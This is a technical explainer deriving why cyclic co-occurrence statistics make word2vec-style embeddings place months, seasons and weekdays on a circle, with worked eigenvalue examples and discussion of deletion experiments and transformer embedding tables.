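If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, vectors that reproduce those co-occurrences lie on a circle. The proof uses little more than school trigonometry. It starts from a result about what word2vec learns, which reduces a question about training to one about a table of numbers.

### What word2vec learns

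Levy and Goldberg's proof that word2vec factorizes a PMI table assumes longer vectors than anyone uses. Shorter vectors can keep only part of the table, and Karkada, Simon and colleagues worked out which part in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025).

They replaced word2vec's training objective with a simpler formula that is nearly the same when inner products are small, and they gave each word one vector instead of two. In this version, a pair of words with inner product $x$ contributes

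$$P_{ij}\left(\frac{x^2}{4}-x\right)+P_iP_j\left(\frac{x^2}{4}+x\right)$$

to the error that training minimizes. The first term favours a high inner product for words that really co-occur, and the second favours a low one for words paired at random. Completing the square gives

$$\frac{P_{ij}+P_iP_j}{4}\,\big(x-M^*_{ij}\big)^2+\text{constant}$$

so the best inner product is exactly the pair's entry in $M^*$. Take a pair like January and February in the first section, with 300 real co-occurrences and 100 expected by chance. The error is proportional to $100x^2-200x$, which is lowest at $x=1$.

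The factor in front of the square gives frequent pairs more weight. Karkada, Simon and colleagues instead weighted all pairs equally, which they argue is close to the effect of word2vec's own adjustments for very common words. Training then becomes an ordinary least-squares fit to $M^*$. By a standard theorem, the best fit with $d$ numbers per word comes from keeping the table's $d$ leading eigenvectors, which are its strongest patterns, and multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue.

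If training starts from very small random vectors, it picks up these patterns roughly one at a time, strongest first. A pattern with twice the eigenvalue takes about half as long to appear. On Wikipedia, the earliest patterns correspond to people's names, government and geography. Two patterns with equal eigenvalues appear together, so in this theory a circle grows in both dimensions at once instead of starting as a line.

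The approximations seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. With 2 billion words of Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 and 200 numbers per word, ordinary word2vec solved 68.0 per cent of a standard set of analogies. Vectors computed directly from $M^*$ solved 66.3 per cent. Vectors computed the same way from PMI solved only 8.4 per cent, because pairs that hardly ever co-occur have very large negative PMI, and fitting them uses most of the vectors' capacity. This is the main reason for using $M^*$ here.

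Karkada and colleagues did not test GloVe, and their theorem doesn't cover it. GloVe weights each pair according to its count, and most such weightings have no known formula for the patterns that survive. GloVe's poor circle of months therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but the theorem can't explain it.

### Why a cyclic table has waves in it

Suppose for now that the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce $M^*$ fully. Then the Gram matrix of the twelve months is their 12 by 12 block of $M^*$, and we can ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

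Karkada and colleagues assume in their 2026 paper that this block has translation symmetry, meaning each entry depends only on the gap between the two months. The kernel $C(d)$ is the entry for a gap of $d$ months. January's row is $C(0), C(1), C(2)$ and so on, and February's row is the same list shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the start. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.

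An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the table merely rescales when it multiplies the list. For a circulant table we can guess the eigenvectors. Take $N$ words in a cycle and a cosine wave that goes round $n$ times, with the value $\cos(2\pi nm/N)$ at word $m$. Multiplying the table by this wave gives, at word $m$,

$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi n(m+d)}{N}=\cos\frac{2\pi nm}{N}\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi nd}{N}-\sin\frac{2\pi nm}{N}\sum_d C(d)\sin\frac{2\pi nd}{N}$$

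The last sum is zero. A step of $d$ months forward and a step of $d$ months back have the same co-occurrence but opposite sines, so they cancel. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

$$\lambda_n=\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi nd}{N}$$

The wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_n$. The same steps with a sine wave give the same $\lambda_n$.

This equality makes the shape a circle. After scaling, the cosine and sine give word $m$ the coordinates

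$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_n}{N}}\cos\frac{2\pi nm}{N},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_n}{N}}\sin\frac{2\pi nm}{N}$$

which lie on a circle of radius $\sqrt{2\lambda_n/N}$. For $n=1$ the months go round once in calendar order. If the two eigenvalues differed, the circle would be an oval. Since they are equal, no axis in the plane is special, and it means nothing if January happens to be at the top of a plot.

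The wave with $n=0$ has the same value at every word and has no partner. It disappears when we subtract the average vector before finding the principal components. If $N$ is even, the wave that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ from word to word also has no partner, because its sine would be zero at every word.

The first two principal components show the circle only if the once-round wave also has the largest eigenvalue. In the sum for $\lambda_1$, months up to two steps away have positive weights and months four or more steps away have negative ones, so the sum is large when near months co-occur often and distant months rarely. For a wave that goes round three times, neighbouring months have a weight of zero and months two steps apart have a weight of $-1$, so frequent co-occurrence of months two steps apart lowers its eigenvalue. As long as co-occurrence falls steadily with the gap between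 months, the once-round wave has the largest eigenvalue.

### The four seasons, worked out

The four seasons are few enough to do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose that each season has an $M^*$ entry of 1 with itself, 0.4 with the seasons next to it and 0.1 with the opposite season. Winter and spring then co-occur 1.5 times as often as they would by chance, and winter and summer about 1.1 times as often as they would by chance.

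| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The formula for $\lambda_n$ gives

$$\lambda_0=1+0.4+0.1+0.4=1.9$$
$$\lambda_1=1+0-0.1+0=0.9\quad\text{(for both the cosine and the sine)}$$
$$\lambda_2=1-0.4+0.1-0.4=0.3$$

The circle has radius $\sqrt{2\times0.9/4}=\sqrt{0.45}\approx0.67$. The constant and the alternating wave have no partner, so their coordinates are $\sqrt{1.9/4}\approx0.69$ and $\pm\sqrt{0.3/4}\approx\pm0.27$.

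| | Constant | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Spring | 0.69 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Summer | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Autumn | 0.69 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

We can check that these vectors reproduce the table. The squares of the coordinates are 0.475, 0.45 and 0.075, which gives

- winter with itself: $0.475+0.45+0.075=1$
- winter with spring: $0.475+0-0.075=0.4$
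- winter with summer: $0.475-0.45+0.075=0.1$

The calculation puts the seasons at the corners of a square in the right order, although its only information about that order came from the three co-occurrence values.

The last column produces the saddle. Seen from above, the seasons lie on the circle, but winter and summer are raised by 0.27 and spring and autumn are lowered by the same amount. If $x$ and $y$ are the cosine and sine coordinates, the height is proportional to $x^2-y^2$, so the points lie on a saddle surface. The twice-a-year wave produces the saddle of the twelve months in the same way, and researchers call that shape a "Pringle" after the crisp.

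The saddle is the smaller effect. If we drop the alternating column, the inner products change only from 1, 0.4 and 0.1 to about 0.93, 0.48 and 0.03. With four words, the condition for the circle to come first is also very simple. The difference between the two eigenvalues is

$$\lambda_1-\lambda_2=2\,\big(C(1)-C(2)\big)$$

so the circle outranks the alternating wave exactly when neighbouring seasons co-occur more than opposite ones do.

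### How far the circle stands out

For the months, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the gap. They measure the year on a scale from −1 to 1, so a full year has length 2 and a month has length 1/6. Their kernel is

$$C(\Delta)=\sum_{j=-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-|\Delta+2j|/\sigma}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap and $\sigma$ sets how far the association reaches. The sum is there because the cycle repeats. When "April" appears near "January", the text may mean the January just past, the one coming up or one further away, and all of these contribute to the same count. This is called a periodized exponential kernel.

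When there are many evenly spaced words, the kernel gives the wave that goes round $n$ times a strength of

$$a_n^2=\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}$$

The corresponding coordinates are $\sqrt{2/N}\,a_n$ times a cosine and a sine. Their overall scale depends on conventions in the formula, so the ratios between waves are more informative than the values.

| Reach of the association ($\sigma$) | Once a year ($a_1^2$) | Twice a year ($a_2^2$) | Three times a year ($a_3^2$) | Circle ÷ saddle |
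|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (0.6 months) | 0.182 | 0.143 | 0.106 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 (1.8 months) | 0.318 | 0.132 | 0.067 | 2.4 |
| 1 (6 months) | 0.184 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 3.7 |

If the association reaches only a little way, each word is similar to itself and to hardly anything else, and all waves have nearly the same strength. If it reaches further, the slow waves pull ahead. The ratio of the circle to the saddle is

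$$\frac{a_1^2}{a_2^2}=\frac{1+4\sigma^2\pi^2}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2}$$

which is always below 4. The circle therefore has at most four times the variance of the saddle and at most twice its amplitude. Even at this limit, the two components of the circle hold only 61 per cent of the total variance. The rest is in faster waves, which is why a circle of months looks flat in a plot of two components and rippled in three.

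For a small number of words there is an exact version. If co-occurrence shrinks by a factor $q$ with each step, the strengths are proportional to

$$\frac{1-q^2}{1-2q\cos(2\pi n/N)+q^2}$$

For twelve months the ratio is then at most 3.7 instead of 4. In text8 the once-a-year pair of eigenvalues averages 1.88 and the twice-a-year pair 0.82, a ratio of 2.3. The formula gives this ratio if $q$ is about 0.58. That value is reasonable, but the match doesn't test the formula, because two free parameters, the scale and the rate of decay, are fitted to only two numbers. Karkada and colleagues' plot of co-occurrence against the gap on Wikipedia is better evidence for the exponential shape, since the curve fits at every gap except zero.

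The exception at zero concerns how often a month appears near itself. Adding $\kappa$ to every self-entry adds $\kappa$ to every eigenvalue, so the waves and their order stay the same, as Karkada and colleagues point out. But the ratios between eigenvalues change. If the self-entries in the season example were 0.8 instead of 1, the eigenvalues would be 0.7 and 0.1, and the circle would have seven times the variance of the saddle. The limit of four holds only where the kernel also fits at zero.

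### What a weekend does to a ring of days

The derivation assumes that the days differ only in their place in the week. Weekend days clearly differ in other ways, and a small example shows roughly how much this matters.

If the $M^*$ entries for the seven days are 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 at gaps of zero, one, two and three days, the eigenvalues are 1.23 for the circle, and 0.59 and 0.48 for the waves that go round twice and three times. The days are evenly spaced around the circle, 51 degrees apart.

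Now suppose that many words go with both Saturday and Sunday. To represent this, add an amount $w$ to the entry for Saturday with Sunday and to the entry of each of the two days with itself. The pattern that competes with the circle has one value for both weekend days and another for all five workdays. We can measure its strength on the same scale as the eigenvalues. It is 10/7 times the squared distance between the average weekend vector and the average workday vector, which in this example is

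$$1+\frac{10}{7}\,w$$

This exceeds the circle's 1.23 once $w$ is above 0.16. That is a modest weekend effect, with Saturday and Sunday co-occurring 1.8 times as often as chance predicts instead of 1.5 times.

The weekend pattern overlaps with the circle, so the circle doesn't simply drop to second place at that point. A wave that goes round once and peaks between Saturday and Sunday already separates the weekend from the middle of the week, and it accounts for 65 per cent of the weekend pattern. As $w$ grows, the first principal component therefore changes gradually from this wave into a contrast between weekend and workdays, and it becomes closer to the contrast when $w$ reaches about 0.46. The weekend term doesn't affect the second component, which is the circle's other axis and runs from the start of the week to its end.

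| $w$ | Saturday with Sunday, relative to chance | First two eigenvalues | Saturday to Sunday | Sunday to Monday | Monday to Tuesday | Tuesday to Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.23, 1.23 | 51° | 51° | 51° | 51° |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.44, 1.23 | 44° | 66° | 42° | 50° |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.81, 1.23 | 37° | 81° | 32° | 49° |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.21, 1.23 | 33° | 90° | 26° | 47° |

The other half of the week is a mirror image, so Friday is as far from Saturday as Monday is from Sunday. All seven days stay in the right order, even in the last row. But the ring has a large gap on either side of the weekend. Monday and Tuesday are only a little over half as far apart in the plane as they were, so random errors in the counts could swap them.

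This might explain why weekdays form poor circles in static embeddings, but nobody seems to have tested it. It would explain a squashed ring more easily than a scrambled one. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B, which are slightly less uneven than those in the second row, but many things besides a weekend effect could cause that unevenness.

Karkada and colleagues also worked out a model in which additional patterns leave the circle unchanged. Each word in the model has a season and several unrelated attributes, such as singular or plural. Because every attribute is equally common at every time of year, the attributes get their own directions at right angles to the seasonal waves. Being a weekend day does distort the circle of weekdays, because it applies only to two neighbouring days.

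Financial news might produce a quarterly pattern in the months, which would also be at right angles to the circle. March, June, September and December are evenly spaced around the year, so a contrast between them and the other eight months is a wave that repeats four times and has no once-a-year part. With the text8 eigenvalues and an exponential kernel, the entries between these four months would have to rise by about 0.7 for this contrast to outrank the circle. That is a large change, roughly from 1.5 to 3.4 times the chance level.

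Even then, the circle would only move to the second and third components. The GloVe test covered every pair of components, so it would probably have found the circle there. A quarterly pattern alone is therefore not a good explanation for the disordered months in GloVe.

### How well the assumptions hold

The derivation assumes that co-occurrence depends only on the gap, that the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce $M^*$, and that $M^*$ has no negative eigenvalues. None of these conditions holds exactly for real text.

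The month table in text8 is close to circulant, and its small departures from exact symmetry have limited effect. They make the two eigenvalues of the once-a-year pair unequal, which is why the measured circle is slightly oval. They could disturb the order of the months only by mixing this pair with faster waves, and small departures cause little mixing when the pair's eigenvalues are well separated from those of the faster waves, as they are in text8.

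The assumption also requires evenly spaced words. There is no simple formula for unevenly spaced words, such as US states on a map, so Karkada and colleagues computed the patterns numerically. The strongest patterns still varied slowly across the country.

**Enough dimensions.** No practical embedding has as many dimensions as $M^*$ has independent patterns, so training keeps only some of them. As with GloVe, the circle then depends on whether the seasonal cosine and sine are strong enough across the whole vocabulary to be kept.

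Depending on the training target, adding dimensions can remove the circle. Prieto and colleagues obtained the circle differently, by training autoencoders to compress lists of which words appear in a passage and then recover the lists. In a test with twelve artificial features that were correlated in a cycle, a network with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposing pairs. With twelve, each feature had its own direction and the circle disappeared.

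In the season example, a linear autoencoder finds the same waves as word2vec but gives each wave it keeps a strength of 1, whatever the eigenvalue. If it keeps only the circle, the inner products are 0.5 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbours and −0.5 for opposites. If it keeps all four waves, they are 1, 0 and 0, and the cycle is lost. An autoencoder uses correlations between words only because it has too few dimensions to store each word separately. Word2vec is trained to fit the co-occurrences themselves, so extra dimensions bring the months' inner products closer to the cyclic table.

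Prieto and colleagues trained networks on real text, using 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 words, and the months formed a circle. They argue that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours this kind of solution, because sharing directions between correlated words needs smaller weights than giving each word its own direction.

A table of the inner products of a set of vectors with each other has no negative eigenvalues, because each eigenvalue is a sum of squares. But about half of the eigenvalues of $M^*$ on Wikipedia are negative. Karkada and colleagues (2025) could ignore these because a model with one 200-dimensional vector per word keeps only the 200 largest positive eigenvalues.

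Ordinary word2vec can fit a pattern with a negative eigenvalue by giving the word and context vectors opposite signs. The word vectors on their own then behave as if the eigenvalue were positive. Suppose neighbouring seasons had an entry of 0.6 instead of 0.4. The eigenvalues would be 2.3 for the constant, 0.9 for the circle and −0.1 for the alternating wave. Changing −0.1 to 0.1 moves the inner product of a season with itself from 1 to 1.05, that of neighbouring seasons from 0.6 to 0.55, and that of opposite seasons from 0.1 to 0.15. These shifts are slight, and the circle keeps its radius.

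On Wikipedia, the sign changes affect patterns across the whole vocabulary, so they can also change the radius. Predicting it would require the counts for all 25,000 words, not just the months. Karkada and colleagues fitted their kernel to the months' entries in the original $M^*$, but the vectors reproduce the modified table, so their prediction of the circle's absolute size is usually wrong. The relative sizes of the waves and the number of times each one goes round do appear to match. The proof also still holds, because the modified table, too, depends mainly on the gap.

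### Other symmetries

Storan and colleagues extended the proof from cycles to many other symmetries, each with its own set of waves. For example, the co-occurrences of Bach's chords stay roughly the same when every chord moves up by the same interval, and also when an inversion swaps major and minor chords. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor chords. Averages that respect both symmetries account for 82 per cent of the variation in the chord table with 19 adjustable numbers, compared with 83 per cent with 26 numbers for the first symmetry alone.

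For stars and constellations, the relevant distance is the angle between them in the sky, and the predicted shape is a sphere. Storan and colleagues found a rough sphere in four public-domain astronomy books totaling 131,000 words. The mean cosine between the objects' vectors and their true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled labels. They had picked these four from 24 books because co-occurrence in them followed position in the sky, so the result shows what happens when a text has the symmetry but not how often texts have it. In text8, which is 130 times as long, co-occurrence had almost no relation to position, because the names mostly appear there in other senses.

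## Does the circle survive when month pairs are removed from the counts?

The circle survives, so the months' own pair counts can't be its only source. In the deletion experiment mentioned earlier, Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry in their Wikipedia table to zero, the value expected by chance, including each month's entry with itself. The months still formed a circle in calendar order, and their Gram matrix came close to the original month counts, which had been removed from the calculation.

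The edit sets 144 of the 625 million entries to zero and leaves 24,988 of the 25,000 entries in each month's row unchanged. But the proof from pair counts uses only those 144 entries. They now contain no information about the order of the months, so the order must come from the entries that link months to other words.

Storan and colleagues did the reverse in text8, computing their month circle from only the 12 by 12 block of month-pair counts. The two experiments suggest that either part of the counts is enough on its own to produce the circle.

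### Editing a table or deleting sentences

The abstract of Karkada and colleagues' paper describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. They changed entries in the co-occurrence table, which is a different operation.

In the sentence "Heavy snow fell in January and February", the edit stops counting January and February as a pair but still counts each month with "snow". Deleting the sentence would also remove the pairs with "snow" and make both month names rarer.

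Deletion would also push the month pairs below chance. If two months never appeared in the same window, their entry would be −2 instead of zero. All pairs of different months would get the same −2, so this wouldn't favour any order, but it would disturb the counts more than the edit does. Some month pairs would remain, because a sixteen-word window can run from one sentence into the next.

Editing the counts is therefore a clean test of whether the months' co-occurrences with other words contain the calendar order. It doesn't show the effect of training on text without those sentences, and nobody seems to have published that experiment with month names.

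The edit also covers only the twelve full month names. Abbreviations such as "jan" and "feb" are probably common enough in Wikipedia to be among the 25,000 words, and the edit left their counts with the full names unchanged. Those counts could restore some of the months' order. Repeating the edit with the abbreviations included would show how much.

### The words that carry the order

Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" link the months indirectly. December and January both appear near "ski", so they get similar vectors even if the table has no count for December and January together.

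Karkada and colleagues tested this with a much smaller table of only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words. They again set the counts for month pairs to the level expected by chance. The months still came out in the right order, and this time the calculation of the axes included May.

The control words were the numbers from "one" to "seventeen", which outnumber the ten seasonal words but show no seasonal pattern in how they co-occur with the months. When these were added to the table, the months came out in no clear order, so helper words have to be seasonal, not merely frequent.

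To find seasonal words, Karkada and colleagues compared every word's vector with the twelve month vectors. They treated the twelve results as weights around a clock face, from January at one o'clock to December at twelve, and found their balance point. This point is at the centre for a word equally close to all months, and far from it, towards the winter months, for a winter word. Its distance from the centre is the word's seasonality score. The 100 words with the highest scores gave a very good reconstruction.

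This selection has a weakness, because it uses the calendar order that the experiment is meant to recover. Someone could search the 25,000 words for ones that rise and fall with the months in alphabetical order, and might get a rough alphabetical circle. This is a smaller worry because the main experiment used the whole vocabulary, and because the error also fell as Karkada and colleagues added randomly drawn helper words, though more slowly than with seasonal ones.

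The error was the mismatch that remained after rotating the reconstructed months to fit the true arrangement as well as possible. With $H$ seasonal helpers, the error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt H$, so going from ten helpers to a hundred reduces it by a factor of about three. The error in an average of independent noisy measurements falls at the same rate. Each helper gives a rough indication of where a month belongs in the year, and the errors partly cancel.

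### A model with a hidden season

Karkada and colleagues also give a model of how the pattern gets into the text. Every passage has a time of year $t$, which the embedding program never sees. Each word $i$ has a peak time $t_i$, and its frequency in passages about time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big)$$

The function $g$ is highest at the word's peak, falls steadily towards the opposite time of year and averages zero over the whole year. Once the time of year is fixed, words occur independently of each other, so a January passage that mentions "snow" is no more likely than other January passages to mention "February".

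The co-occurrence of two words is then an average over the year:

$$P(i,j)=P(i)P(j)\,\big(1+\tilde K(t_i-t_j)\big)$$

where $\tilde K(\Delta)$ is the average of $g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)$ over all times $u$. PMI is the logarithm of the last bracket, so it depends only on how far apart the two words' peaks are. This is the translation symmetry that the proof from pair counts had to assume. Here it follows from the model, and it holds for every seasonal word, including the months. The table is circulant, and its Fourier modes put the words on a circle.

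Suppose each word's frequency follows a cosine over the year, varying by 50 per cent above and below its average. Four points in the year are enough to work out the averages exactly. The first three rows below give each word's frequency relative to its yearly average, and the last three give the products of two words' frequencies. "Blossom" stands for a word that peaks in spring.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Average |
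|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "December", "ski" | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| "blossom" | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "beach" | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| December × ski | 2.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.125 |
| December × blossom | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| December × beach | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |

Words with the same season co-occur 12.5 per cent more often than expected by chance, and words from opposite seasons 12.5 per cent less often. Words a quarter of a year apart co-occur exactly as often as expected by chance. For a gap of $\Delta$ months, the excess over chance is $0.125\cos(2\pi\Delta/12)$, which is 10.8 per cent for neighbouring months.

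If one word varies by a fraction $a$ and the other by $b$, the largest excess is $ab/2$. A word with no season has $b=0$, so it co-occurs with every month at the chance rate, which is why the number words failed.

The cosine is too smooth to match real months. It gives the circle about 32 times the variance of the saddle, while the ratio for the text8 months was 2.3. The finer detail in real months must come from words with sharper peaks, as "Christmas" surely has, or from direct month pairs such as "January and February", and probably from both.

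The model contains no lists of months and no phrases like "from March to April". A circle still appears because people write about snow, harvests and holidays at different times of year, and their use of month names follows the same yearly cycle. In real text, the circle therefore reflects these seasonal patterns as well as the habit of listing the months in order.

Text from both hemispheres could test this. In a corpus drawn equally from each, "ski" would co-occur with both January and July, so weather words would give a twice-a-year wave and no circle. Only words for events that fall on the same date everywhere, such as "Christmas", would still support the once-a-year wave.

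### Why 144 entries matter so little

Each month's position in a pattern depends on its whole row of the table. If $\phi$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, its value for January is

$$\phi_{\text{Jan}}=\frac1\lambda\sum_j M^*_{\text{Jan},j}\,\phi_j$$

Suppose 1,000 words besides the months follow the seasons. Removing the month pairs then takes twelve terms out of each month's sum of about a thousand terms. Every month's value falls by roughly 1 per cent, so the circle shrinks slightly and keeps its shape.

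Karkada and colleagues make the same argument with eigenvalues. In the cosine example, the once-a-year pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.0625 times the number of seasonal words, or about 63 for a thousand words. The deleted block has an eigenvalue of 0.75, and by a standard theorem, removing it can't shift any eigenvalue by more than that. This limit stays the same however many seasonal words there are.

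The argument again requires a clear gap in strength between the seasonal pattern and other patterns in the vocabulary. The seasonal cosine and sine are equally strong, so they can mix, but mixing them only rotates the circle.

The ten-word experiment needs another explanation, because there the edit removes twelve of only 22 terms. Suppose $H$ helpers are spread evenly through the year and are as seasonal as the months. In the once-a-year pattern, let the wave have height $m$ for months and $h$ for helpers. After the edit, months get support only from helpers, while helpers get it from both groups:

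$$\mu m=Hh,\qquad \mu h=12m+Hh$$

Here $\mu$ is the eigenvalue in convenient units. Solving these equations gives the radius of the month circle relative to its radius before the edit.

| Helper words | Radius after the edit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

In theory, the circle stays perfectly round and in order even with ten helpers, because removing the month pairs affects all twelve months equally. In practice, helpers cluster in some seasons and their counts are noisy. Both problems distort the circle, and using more helpers reduces them.

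The fit also cannot match the edited entries exactly if each word has a single vector. A month's inner product with itself is zero only if its vector is all zeros, and then its inner product with "ski" or any other word is zero too. Training therefore has to balance errors on the 144 zeros against errors on the roughly 600,000 entries that connect months with the rest of the vocabulary.

Karkada and colleagues claim this robustness only for moderate dimensions. The edit creates weak patterns that involve almost only the months, and an embedding of 1,000 dimensions mostly leaves them out. With separate word and context vectors and as many dimensions as words, training would fit these patterns too, and the products between months would be exactly zero.

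### Analogies survive deletion too

In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) did the harder experiment of deleting real sentences and training again, for analogies such as "king" to "queen". For each relation, such as country and capital, they deleted every sentence containing a pair with that relation from a web corpus of 3 billion words, then trained word2vec again. In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's vocabulary. For months, the stricter version would mean deleting every sentence that names two of them.

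| Relation | Accuracy, full text | Pairs deleted | Any two words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% |
| World capitals | 49.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% |
| Nationalities (Greece, Greek) | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Average of six relations | 51.9% | 43.7% | 41.2% |

Most of the ability remains, but the loss is more than "marginal", the paper's word for it, especially for capitals. Having fewer mentions of each word is not the main cause. When Chiang and colleagues replaced each deleted sentence with two others, each containing one word of the pair, the averages rose only to 43.9 and 42.7 per cent.

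The retrained model ranked Barcelona and Valencia highest and Madrid fifth as the Spanish counterpart of Canberra. Other words were enough to place Madrid among large Spanish cities, but without the sentences that paired it with Spain, the model could no longer identify it as the capital. Deleting sentences might affect the months similarly, preserving the broad circle but blurring the distinction between neighbouring months.

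Korchinski and colleagues edited table entries instead, as Karkada and colleagues later did for months. They set the PMI of the analogy pairs to zero in a Wikipedia table of 10,000 words, and accuracy hardly fell. Their explanation, too, is that the edit is small compared with the important eigenvalues. In a model vocabulary of $n$ words where every word loses the entry with its partner, the total change is of order $\sqrt n$, while those eigenvalues are of order $n$. As the number of dimensions grows, though, the embedding also picks up noise from the edit, and the analogies eventually fail. This supports limiting the claim about months to embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions.

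### Are there helper words for weekdays?

Nobody seems to have repeated the deletion experiment with weekdays. Gupta and colleagues, among others, find the days arranged in a ring in language model activations, but the activations don't show which words in the text produced the ring. The hidden-season model would work for a week as well as for a year if enough words rise and fall in frequency over seven days.

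Some words are used more on certain days of the week. *Macroscopic and microscopic statistical properties observed in blog entries* (2009) lists "hospital", "office" and "school" as words that bloggers use more on working days, but notes that most words need no correction for the day of the week. In *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (2011), Saturday tweets contain more about leisure and family than Tuesday tweets, and less about work and school.

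These words mostly separate the weekend from the working week, which isn't enough to produce a circle. If every helper word belonged either to working days or to the weekend, Monday to Friday would have identical links to the helpers. With the day pairs removed from the counts, the seven days would form two clusters, with no order inside either.

Words tied to a single day, such as "Ash" for Wednesday and "Good" for Friday, wouldn't help much either, because they set that day apart from the others without making neighbouring days similar. "Ski" helps with the months because it goes with several of them in a row.

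Mood words are better candidates. *Identifying long-term periodic cycles and memories of collective emotion* (2019) finds a seven-day rhythm in all six emotions it tracks on social media, with fatigue higher on Mondays and tension rising on Fridays. In *Mental Representations of Weekdays*, Ellis, Wiseman and Jenkins (2015) asked 60 students to list words they associated with each day, and had other people rate the words' emotional tone. Pleasantness rose from Monday to Friday and dipped slightly at the weekend. Within the working week, adjacent days were always the most similar in emotional tone.

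A gradual change like this could put Monday to Friday in order, but the signal may be weak midweek. The students gave fewer general associations for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday than for the other days, and Ellis and colleagues found that their names are also rarer in books and on web pages. With fewer associated words and lower counts, these three days would be the easiest to confuse.

All of this evidence about embeddings is indirect. The blog and social media studies record the day people posted, while an embedding depends on which words appear near "Tuesday". The associations come from students, and an encyclopaedia is unlikely to mention how Mondays feel. A simple test, still missing, would adapt the seasonality score to a seven-day cycle, apply it to the co-occurrences of the seven day names with every other word, and check whether it finds words that peak in each part of the week.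 Karkada and colleagues have published their code, so a first attempt could use the same Wikipedia table.

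## Is a circle in a trained network's embedding layer the same kind of evidence?

A circle in a language model's input embedding layer is weaker evidence that the shape comes from word counts than a circle in word2vec is. The layer only looks up each token's row in a table, but training sets the numbers in those rows by passing errors back through every later layer. Training can therefore give the table a shape that suits those layers, whatever the word counts look like.

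GPT-2 contains an example in its table of positions, which is separate from its table of tokens and has one row for each of the 1,024 places in its window. According to the post *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, three dimensions account for 90 per cent of the variation among these rows in the smallest GPT-2, and the rows form a helix in those dimensions. Co-occurrence counts can't explain this, because every full-length training passage contains every position exactly once. The later layers need information about the relative positions of words, and training them together with the table produced the curve. A ring of months could in principle form the same way.

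The layers above an embedding table also affect what it stores about tokens, even when the training text is the same. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, each with about 300 million adjustable numbers, and tested whether a linear classifier could read the last digit of a number from its row in the table. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for a transformer and 78 for Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design. For an LSTM, an older recurrent design, it scored at chance until Fu and colleagues added shortcuts that let a layer's input bypass that layer.

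### One table with two jobs

Many language models use the same table at both ends, an arrangement called tied embeddings. After the last layer, the model has a vector $h$ that summarizes the passage so far. It scores each candidate for the next token by the inner product of $h$ with that token's row $u_j$, and turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$. Each training step then moves the row in proportion to

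$$(y_j-p_j)\,h$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all others. This pulls the row of the correct token towards $h$ and pushes the others away. "February" and "March" get similar rows if they fit similar passages. That is close to what word2vec does, except that $h$ comes from many layers of processing instead of a second table.

When an embedding table is used for input, a token's row changes only when the token appears in the passage, and the correction reaches the row through all the layers above. A tied table is used for both input and output, so each row receives both kinds of correction, and a circle there could come from either.

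Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, provide some evidence about which role matters more. They measured the similarity of every pair of rows for 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these similarities between models of the same family. The larger Llama 3 models have separate input and output tables. Their output tables agreed well with those of other Llama 3 models, while their input tables agreed poorly. This suggests that much of the regular geometry in a tied table comes from scoring outputs. Gemma 2 fits this pattern less well, since its models have tied tables but showed low similarity to each other.

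### How isolated is each case?

A circle has fewer possible explanations when there is less processing between the vectors and the training target. The table below lists cases from the least processing to the most.

| Case | Training target | Between the vectors and the answer | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized counts | None | Nothing | Circle in text8 and Wikipedia |
| word2vec | Tell real word pairs from random ones | One inner product | Circle expected from theory; GloVe, a close relative, gave a loose arc |
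| One-layer autoencoder | Recover the list of words in a passage | A weighted sum, an offset and a cut-off at zero | Circle |
| Small transformer's embedding table | List the words seen so far | Attention and a feed-forward network | Circle |
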